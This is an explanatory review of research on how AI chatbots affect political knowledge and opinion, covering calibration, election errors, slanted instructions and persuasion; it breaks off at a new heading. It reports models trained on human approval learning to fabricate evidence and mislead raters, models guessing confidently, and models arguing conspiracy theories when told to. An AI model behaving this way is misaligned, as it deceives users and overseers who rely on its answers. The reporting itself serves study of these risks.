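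Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported what looked like a clear case of a model learning to convince people of wrong answers. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on ratings.) The model answered a question about a story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was right. After training, they approved of the model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. A test with computer programs gave similar results.

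Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the experiment. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the story. With little chance to learn the right answers, the model could gain mainly by being persuasive. When the researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. However, they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them that human raters realistically work with limited information.

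Both sides are partly right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the incentive matters much less when the model and the reward model have the information they need. On many political questions, raters lack that information. Few could check an estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, especially in three minutes.

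Newer work tries to repair the reward model directly. *HARVE* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is good, and the other has the same length, structure and tone but contains a planted flaw, such as a fake authority, a gap in the reasoning or a missing caveat. The method takes the pairs that fool a given reward model, looks for patterns in the model's internal activity associated with the flaws, and removes their influence on the final score. Someone still has to know which answer is good, so the method is less useful where informed people disagree about which one is.

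### Telling Grok to challenge the mainstream

Elon Musk presents xAI's Grok as a truth-seeking model that will contradict the consensus when the consensus is wrong. This addresses a real problem, because raters who judge answers by familiarity will tend to reward conventional opinion. But telling a model to challenge the mainstream pushes it away from mainstream views, which are often right, before it has processed any evidence.

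Musk's social network X has an "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok gives the background to another user's post. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) recreated the feature from its published instructions in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. They generated five explanations per post, each consisting of three short claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified every claim as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

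When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported it and only 4% opposed it. The team summarised the difference in this measure:

Support bias = P(pro-life claim, given a pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim, given a pro-choice post)

Grok backed pro-life posts about 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts (95% interval of 9 to 38 points). It also contradicted pro-life posts less often, but only by about 4 points.

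One of the four guidelines in the published instructions is to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. ("Based" is approving internet slang for someone who speaks their mind whatever others think.) The team repeated the test, leaving out a different guideline each time. Including the "truthful and based" guideline raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias differed significantly from zero. None of the other guidelines significantly increased both biases.

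The guideline's wording favours neither side on abortion, but if Grok treats the pro-choice view as mainstream, challenging the mainstream means making the pro-life case. The team removed the whole guideline, so the test can't show whether "truthful", "based" or the call to challenge mainstream narratives was responsible, though the last seems most likely. They also measured which side the claims supported, not whether the claims were true. The audit covers one topic, uses posts from a 2016 dataset and relies on one AI judge, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

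### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written entirely by Grok. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and the company presented Grokipedia as a more neutral alternative. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested that claim on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world and had articles in both encyclopedias. Four AI judges (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then compared the ratings with political scientists' assessments of each politician's party.

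On average, the judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. In both encyclopedias, the biased articles were more often flattering than hostile.

Grokipedia favoured politicians from economically right-wing parties, and its rating rose by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right a party stood. Wikipedia showed no significant economic slant. It was more favourable to politicians whose parties supported LGBT equality, by 0.08 points per standard deviation, while Grokipedia was less favourable to them, by 0.10. Wikipedia's critics are therefore right that it has a slant, at least in these ratings, but Grokipedia's is larger.

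No human readers checked the ratings, and the judges applied very different standards. Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have helped Wikipedia. When the team removed the definition and retested 100 pairs of articles, about 94% of the ratings kept the same direction. That answers only part of the objection, because all four judges were presumably trained on a lot of Wikipedia text and may therefore rate its tone as neutral. As with the abortion posts, the ratings do not measure accuracy, and a politician with a good record may deserve a favourable article.

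Vlahos and colleagues could not tell whether Grokipedia's slant comes from Grok's training or from the instructions xAI gave it for writing articles. The instructions are a plausible cause, because Americans saw Grok's ordinary answers as left-leaning in 2025, and a single guideline was enough to tilt the explanations on X.

Grokipedia has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but it can also influence people through other AI systems. Journalists have found ChatGPT citing it as a source, and other developers may include its articles in the text they use to train future models. Those models could then learn Grokipedia's slant during pretraining, before any training for truthfulness begins.

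## Can users tell how far to trust an answer?

They often can't. Chatbots tend to word wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and in experiments people trusted the answers more than their accuracy justified. Models carry some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, and readers judge better when the wording reflects it. But many tests score a model higher for guessing than for admitting ignorance, which gives developers little reason to train for such wording. The problem is more basic for questions of value, which have no agreed right answer to compare the confidence with.

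### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model says it is "90% sure" of each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. Its stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high, so it is poorly calibrated. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Each right answer here adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had given 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21. The overconfident model did no better than one that gave 50% every time, which would also have scored 0.25.

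A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 70% confidence, but that doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Its confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call *discrimination*. Suppose it instead gives 60 answers 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers 40% confidence, of which 16 are right. It still gets 70 right and is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.15, and the user now knows which 40 answers most need checking.

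### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such confident falsehoods to both stages of training.

In pretraining, the model learns to avoid spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has rarely or never seen a particular date can't tell it from 364 equally plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Leaving out some correction terms, they prove that

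error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

Where a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will write some false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be very bad at predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining.

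Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers compete on discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while an admission of ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost *k* points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

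Test scores are probably only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Some errors may also be unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The same review cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model that can usefully estimate its own uncertainty could decline to answer when that uncertainty is high, even if it can never know everything.

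### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The firm has since replaced questions that had become too easy.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The name of this measure is easy to misread. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is:

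Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out right answers altogether. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 59%. It does not mean that 59% of its answers were wrong. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these figures show roughly what a user would get from 100 questions:

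| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is rarely wrong, but it gets fewer than half the questions right. Users may be better off with Fable if they can easily check its answers, and may prefer Argon otherwise. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

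Developers can evidently reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the earlier set of questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Some scoring has also changed as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

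These figures measure how often a model answers when it should not, but not how confident its answers sound. A reader who can't look up the answer has to judge its reliability mainly by its wording.

### What readers take from the wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a model's answer to a question, with an explanation, and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

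Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. This matters for political questions because chatbots often answer them in several paragraphs.

The team then varied the wording of the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both improvements appeared for all three models, though people's estimates generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. The researchers got this result by selecting the matching explanations from ratings they had already collected. Matched wording might work better still for people who use a chatbot for weeks and learn what its phrases mean, but the researchers did not test this.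 The models are also several generations old.

The exact wording also seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and were right more often, because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

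### Missing, vague and conflicting evidence

A chatbot that answers political questions often works from documents it has just retrieved, so its confidence should depend on how good those documents are. Peters and colleagues tested whether it does in their study of German and Dutch parties, which also found that models soften political language. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash the same questions after removing the passage that gave the party's position, rewriting it to be vague, or adding a conflicting passage adapted from another party.

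In the German test, the models' average score for accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence was 97% with clear evidence. It fell to 86% when the evidence was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. The models usually noticed missing evidence. GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen almost always said the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's actual position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

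Peters and colleagues count such answers as failures, which seems a little harsh. A voter who is told that the documents don't cover a question, and then gets an answer clearly labelled as coming from the model's training, can decide whether to check it. But that answer may be out of date if the party has changed its position since the model was trained.

Vague and conflicting evidence caused more serious problems. When the passage was vague, the models acknowledged its limits only 61% of the time, and about a quarter of their answers added unsupported claims. When two passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen frequently adopted the position of whichever passage came first, while Claude mentioned both without fully covering either. For BSW, a party founded in 2024, the models typically merged the conflicting passages into a position that neither supported. The preference for the first passage did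 not appear in the Dutch test.

A missing document is easier to notice than a vague one, and politicians are often vague, sometimes deliberately. A voter who asks an AI system where a party stands on rent control may get a firm answer even though the party has avoided giving one. The voter then has no reason to look further, but might have asked the candidate if told that the manifesto was unclear. The size of the problem in everyday use is uncertain, because the researchers wrote the vague passages with AI, relied on AI judges and did not check the scores against human ratings.

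### Voting dates and ballots

Voting rules differ across all 50 US states, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. A chatbot can easily give a voter the rule for another state or an earlier election, even though voting rules ought to be an easier case, since a registration deadline is a settled fact.

Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI summaries, with questions people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of answers had errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

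Innovating for the Public Good found such errors in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

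In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A voter who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong date may look just like a right one. The published error rates do not show whether the wrong answers sounded less certain than the correct ones.

Links to sources do not solve the problem, and can give readers more reason to trust a mistake. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots, which produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites that the chatbots cited, and much of the false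 information on those sites also appeared to be AI-written.

A chatbot's error rate is also hard to judge without knowing the error rate of what a voter would use instead. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier Velez would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but the tools have become more accurate. This is a good argument for using a chatbot to compare a long list of local candidates, but a weaker one for using it to look up a registration deadline, which a voter can find on the election office's website in a minute or two.

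### Confidence on contested questions

People can check calibration only after finding out which answers were right. On contested questions, that may take years or never happen. The best way to express uncertainty also depends on what people disagree about.

A chatbot can usefully answer a question about a disputed fact with a probability. For example, it could say there is a 70% chance that a particular minimum-wage rise will reduce teenage employment in a state within two years. This claim is specific, and employment figures could later help settle it. One forecast proves little about the chatbot's reliability, but after several hundred, a researcher could check whether about 70% of the claims it gave a 70% chance came true.

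A single percentage leaves out too much when research is unsettled. "50%" could mean that most researchers are unsure, or that half are convinced of one answer and half of the opposite. A chatbot would be more useful if it reported the range of estimates, which methods produce the high and low ones, and how many researchers hold each view. Describing a large majority and a small minority simply as "experts who disagree" would create false balance. Even a careful report depends on who is counted as an expert.

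Probabilities and surveys of experts cannot settle disagreements about values. If a chatbot gave a 70% chance that the minimum wage *ought* to rise, a reader could take the number as the share of people who agree, the strength of the arguments or the model's confidence. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, but nobody can check how accurate those probabilities are, because no later observation shows who was right. A clearer answer would show which values lead to which conclusion.

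Most political questions mix settled facts, uncertain estimates and value judgments, so an answer that expresses the same confidence throughout will mislead. A good answer about the minimum wage could state the current federal rate without hedging, give a range for how an increase would affect jobs, and explain where the choice depends on values.

A well-calibrated model can still be slanted, even on questions of fact. Suppose a model makes 100 factual claims at 80% confidence, half of them favorable to the left and half to the right. If 35 of the left-favorable claims and 45 of the right-favorable ones are correct, the total is 80 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it is overconfident by 10 percentage points on claims that favor the left and underconfident by 10 on those that favor the right. Auditors would find this only if they checked the two groups separately.

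### The cost of constant hedging

A warning that an answer may be wrong is useful only if wrong answers are more likely to carry it than right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right. If its developer adds a warning to every answer, readers can't tell which ten are wrong. If the chatbot instead puts warnings on 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, readers can check those 20 and rely on the other 80, of which 78 are right.

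Constant hedging can also misinform. A chatbot that says vaccines "may not" cause autism, in the same tone it uses for a disputed economic forecast, makes the research seem less clear than it is. Peters and colleagues count such false uncertainty as an error, just as they do false certainty. Readers may also learn to skip warnings they see in every answer, including the few that matter. Caveats also make an answer longer, which could even increase people's trust in it if the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found applies to caveats.

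A cautious model also withholds some answers that it would have got right, and a user who gets too many refusals may switch to a chatbot that guesses. How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong registration deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 90% sure before it gives a date, and otherwise refer the voter to the election office.

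## Do chatbots change people's opinions without being asked to persuade?

They can, but the effects of ordinary answers seem to be small. In one experiment, people who read AI summaries of historical events expressed slightly more liberal opinions afterwards than people who read Wikipedia's. Autocomplete that researchers deliberately biased changed people's opinions much more, and most of them did not notice. But when a chatbot slipped arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, their views barely changed.

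A chatbot's answers can lean to one side because of its training, or because its developer has secretly told it to lean. The user hasn't asked for persuasion in either case. Researchers know more about secret instructions than about unintended slant, and they know most about chatbots that argue openly for a position.

### Learning history from GPT-4o or Wikipedia

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of unintended slant. In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a 1968 campaign by student groups for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, which were factually accurate. They then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether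 strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. To compare results across different scales, researchers often use an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation

On average, readers of the AI summaries were more liberal than the Wikipedia readers by 0.14 standard deviations (*d* = 0.14), a unit based on how widely opinions vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the AI summaries was more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia readers. With no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

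Other participants read summaries that GPT-4o had written from a deliberately liberal or conservative viewpoint. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal summaries moved opinion 0.21 points to the left and the conservative ones 0.11 points to the right. So the default summaries had about half the effect of the liberal ones.

The result for the default summaries is fragile. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. An effect in the whole sample must exist in at least one of these groups, so the groups were probably too small to detect it. About 480 people read each version. If a third of them belonged to each group, the margin of error for a comparison within one group would be roughly 0.15 points, which is larger than the effect. But the team's additional statistical tests moderately favoured no effect within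 the groups, so the overall result needs replication.

Wikipedia, the point of comparison, has a slant of its own, at least in the ratings of politicians' articles that Vlahos and colleagues collected. Participants didn't give their opinions before reading, and there was no group that read nothing, so the 0.1-point difference could mean that GPT-4o moved readers to the left, that Wikipedia moved them to the right, or some of both.

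### Researching with a chatbot or a search engine

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a British trial, shows how much the point of comparison matters. In the trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

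After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it more and false ones less. The gap in belief between true and false statements widened by an estimated 0.26 more than on topics they had not researched. The gain was almost the same with a chatbot as with a search engine (a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

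"As effectively" is slightly too strong. The team had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible, and the interval extends well past that on both sides. The trial makes a large difference unlikely, but either tool could still have a modest advantage. The result is evidence against the fear that people who research politics with a chatbot will end up believing more falsehoods. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that led the work, says such fears may be "somewhat exaggerated", but notes that the trial covered one country, a few models and short sessions.

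After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by an estimated 0.23. There was no detectable difference between the chatbot and search groups (0.02, −0.12 to 0.16), so the shift can't be attributed to chatbots in particular. The facts on these topics may have favoured the progressive statements, or web pages and chatbots may share a slant, since chatbots learn from much of the same text.

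In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and people's beliefs in true and false statements changed about as much as with the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the many experiments in which chatbots do persuade people, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects towards and away from the truth may have cancelled out in the average. People looking up facts may also be harder to sway than people who have agreed to a debate.

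### Writing with biased autocomplete

AI can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected what these people wrote, as judged by 500 others, and how they answered a survey afterwards.

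*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others wrote without help, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the procedure.

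On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the change. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that seeing suggestions can be enough to change people's views.

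The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. People who had AI help moved from their earlier views towards those in the suggestions, while the control group did not. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

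The experiments were not designed to show why this happens, but Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, offered Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the process might begin with the choice of topic. In 1,290 writing sessions about social media, an assistant with a positive bias mostly suggested topics such as global connections and news, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying. The topics people wrote about shifted in the same direction, and a writer who rejects a suggested sentence may still go on to write about its topic.

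The researchers chose the bias and made it consistent, so these results show what a company could do if it chose to bias its autocomplete, not what existing products do. An ordinary assistant with a mild slant would probably have a weaker effect, but the experiments give no way to estimate how much weaker.

### How far open persuasion can go

Experiments in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds give a rough upper limit on how much its ordinary answers might change opinions. The largest set is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them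 with people who had no persuasive conversation.

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Giving the model information about the user, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training after pretraining mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by about 3.5 points.

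The chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the user's moral values. The most persuasive was to provide a lot of information, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This matters for ordinary use because a chatbot that answers a political question at length also makes many claims, whether or not anyone wants it to persuade.

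Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with a model is more persuasive than a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader had a clear advantage over a generic one. Their experiments were smaller and could have missed a moderate difference.

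In 2025 experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, short conversations with chatbots also moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the size of the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. AI may also have become more persuasive since then. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

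### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, which they had tested against professional human fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims by the models. It rated 81% as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to provide a lot of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, the newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

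The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appeared because a model told to make 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

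The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is therefore not inevitable. Training a set of open models on examples of successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. Training that rewarded changes in opinion increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2. A developer who rewards a model for convincing people should expect it to lose some accuracy unless the training also includes fact-checking. Training on ratings of how true an answer seems carries a similar risk.

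A commentary quoted by Nature Asia points out that AI persuasion in the experiments by Lin and colleagues spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model makes more mistakes when it argues for one side, telling it to be truthful may not treat both sides equally.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Chatbots sometimes change people's opinions for the better. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that gave evidence against it. Their belief fell sharply, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15 in two experiments. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve needs other than accuracy and that evidence would hardly affect them. Later trials have supported the finding, though the average effect across nine trials is smaller, at 0.45.

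The same team then removed possible causes one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). They report that the method still worked when they halved the length of the AI's replies, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. It also worked when they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. Only telling the AI to persuade without facts or evidence substantially reduced the effect.

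A chatbot that only gives people relevant facts can change their minds about as well as one that tries to persuade them. This is good when people believe a false conspiracy theory, but it also means that a developer can't prevent a model from influencing opinions on contested questions just by telling it to inform.

The same technique can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it, allowing it to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. Because they started out unsure, the experiment doesn't show that committed sceptics would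 be as easy to convince.

Telling the model to use only accurate information weakened its arguments for the theories, which now raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11 points. An instruction to be truthful can therefore favour the truth without anyone deciding in advance which theories are false.

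Even so, belief rose in conversations where nearly all the model's claims were accurate, because the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context. When the team told GPT-5.2, a newer model, to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory without any special instruction to do so, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed the instruction to promote the theory and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

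Arguments for a theory had much less effect on what people were willing to post than arguments against it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. When they heard the case for it, the proportion rose by less than nine points with every model, and the increase was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately find plausible, although these were only practice posts.

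### When warnings help

In the second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they started writing that the AI might be biased, and told others about the bias afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings worked much better in political conversations. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In one, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some first read a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in their opinions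 by about 48%. It did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general, and telling them which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

The contrast may come from the task. In a conversation, people can see that the argument comes from the chatbot, so those who have read a warning know which statements to doubt. With autocomplete, the argument becomes part of the person's own essay or shapes what they decide to write about. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear next to each biased suggestion. But the two teams also used different wordings, topics and models, which may explain part of the contrast.

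In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds gave up their conspiracy beliefs about as readily as people who did not. Ideally, a warning would reduce the effect of one-sided arguments without reducing the effect of good evidence. A warning that made people more sceptical of everything would also protect false beliefs. To tell which effect a warning has, researchers would need to test it with both one-sided arguments and good evidence in the same experiment.

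### Eight weeks outside the laboratory

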